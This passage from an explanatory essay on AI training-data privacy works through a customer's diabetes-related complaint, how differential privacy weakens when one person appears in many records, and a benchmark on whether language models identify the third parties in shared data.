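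| | The customer writes to the firm | The employee forwards it to the warehouse | The AI company trains on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Customer | Employee | Employee |
| Recipient | Customer service | Warehouse staff | AI company, and perhaps users of its model |
| Person concerned | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Information | Her order and her diabetes | The same | The same |
| Terms | To get her supplies | To get her supplies | To improve a general model |

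The customer did not agree to the forwarding either, but she would expect it because it serves the purpose for which she wrote. Training changes who receives her complaint and on what terms, and nothing in the context of a complaint supports this. The employee's setting does not affect this judgement.

For text on the web, Hannah Brown and colleagues argued in 2022 that developers should train language models only on text explicitly meant for the public, which is stricter than allowing anything a search engine can find. The rule allows a newspaper article but not a leaked private letter. Jonas's public photo of Lea is less clear, because Jonas meant it for the public and she may not have. A developer applying the rule strictly would leave it out.

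The norms are sometimes unsettled. Open-source programmers expect strangers to copy their code and give credit in return, but they formed these expectations before AI tools existed. People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether training fits those expectations.

### Differential privacy and people in several records

For information that does fit, the developer still has to make the training safe. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the result can depend on any one unit of data, usually a record. If a training method has privacy level ε (the Greek letter epsilon), then for every possible result:

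Probability of the result with the record ≤ e^ε × probability of the result without it

A lower level means more privacy. At level 0, the record makes no difference, and at level 2 it can raise or lower the probability of any result by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. Training programs usually enforce this limit by capping how far each record can shift the model's weights and then adding random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so developers have a reason to prefer higher levels.

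If someone thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a particular letter was in the training data, level 2 means that no amount of studying the finished model can justify raising that estimate above about 7 in 1,000.

This limit applies to one record. If ten records mention the customer, because ten employees at different firms pasted her letters, she gets a weaker guarantee. Compare a dataset with all ten and a dataset with none, and remove the records one at a time. Each removal can change the probability of a result by a factor of e², so ten removals can change it by e² multiplied by itself ten times, which is e²⁰:

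| Records that mention her | Her level | Largest possible change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 times |
| 2 | 4 | 55 times |
| 5 | 10 | About 22,000 times |
| 10 | 20 | About 485 million times |

At level 20, the guarantee no longer rules out anything of practical importance. Someone who started with the 1 in 1,000 estimate could end up almost certain. A real model may reveal far less than this worst case, but the developer can no longer promise that.

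Some developers protect each user's whole account instead of each record. This helps a user with a long chat history, but not the customer, because her letters are in ten other people's accounts and the same arithmetic applies. The developer could give her level 2 overall by protecting every account at level 0.2, but simple methods would then need about ten times as much noise for everybody. Alternatively, it could find all ten records and limit their combined influence, but it would have to know that they concern the same woman.

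Differential privacy also does not address the Target problem, and its designers never meant it to. It lets a model learn that people who buy certain supplies usually have diabetes, because the model would learn this with or without any one customer's record.

### Whether models notice the other people

A developer can't read billions of records by hand, so it would need software to find the people mentioned in them and judge whether a use fits. Hussain and colleagues tested whether language models can do this. They used a model to write 97 short scenarios about shared data, such as group photos, contact lists and AI-generated meeting notes. In each, someone was about to share information about others who had not necessarily agreed. They then questioned eight open models and had two of them mark all the answers.

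| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the data belong to several people? | Six of the eight models were right over 90% of the time; the smallest managed only 4% |
| Who else does it concern? | Seven of the eight were right less than 74% of the time |
| Would sharing it be appropriate? | Between 60% and 96%, depending on the model |

The models were better at recognising inappropriate sharing than at identifying the people it affected. The largest one recognised it more than 90% of the time but named the other people correctly only 61% to 64% of the time. Capping one person's total influence on a model depends on identifying the people affected.

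The scores for judging appropriateness also need some caution, because sharing was inappropriate in every scenario and a model that always objected would have scored 100%. The benchmark does not test whether the models can recognise harmless sharing, which a filter must do to be useful to a developer. The eight models were from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, which are well behind the best models of December 2026, so current ones would probably do better. Hussain and colleagues also tested only the models' answers to questions. An earlier benchmark, PrivacyLens, found that such answers do not reliably predict what a model does when it carries out a task.

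### Who judges what fits

Many people would object that the fit rule ignores refusal. *Informed Consent* discusses a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion that would save their life. Doctors must respect the refusal even if everyone else thinks the treatment is best. Similarly, someone may not want their words to help build a product they disapprove of, however safely the developer trains it. And if the developer decides what fits, it has an obvious reason to interpret fit broadly.

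Barocas and Nissenbaum suggest an answer, again from medicine. A review board has to accept that a study's likely benefits justify its risks before researchers ask anyone to join. Consent comes at the end, and patients know there are limits to what anyone may ask of them. For training data, an independent body would judge the fit, and people could still refuse uses that passed. The fit test would remove the worst uses before anyone had to think about them, which would help third parties most, since nobody asks for their consent.

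In the example, the customer's letter fails the test, and the colleague's email and the firm's code almost certainly do too. The annotator's ranking passes because the annotator made it for training, but it ranks replies to a letter that the company is not allowed to use. The company could instead pay someone to invent a complaint about a missing order and have the annotator rank replies to that.
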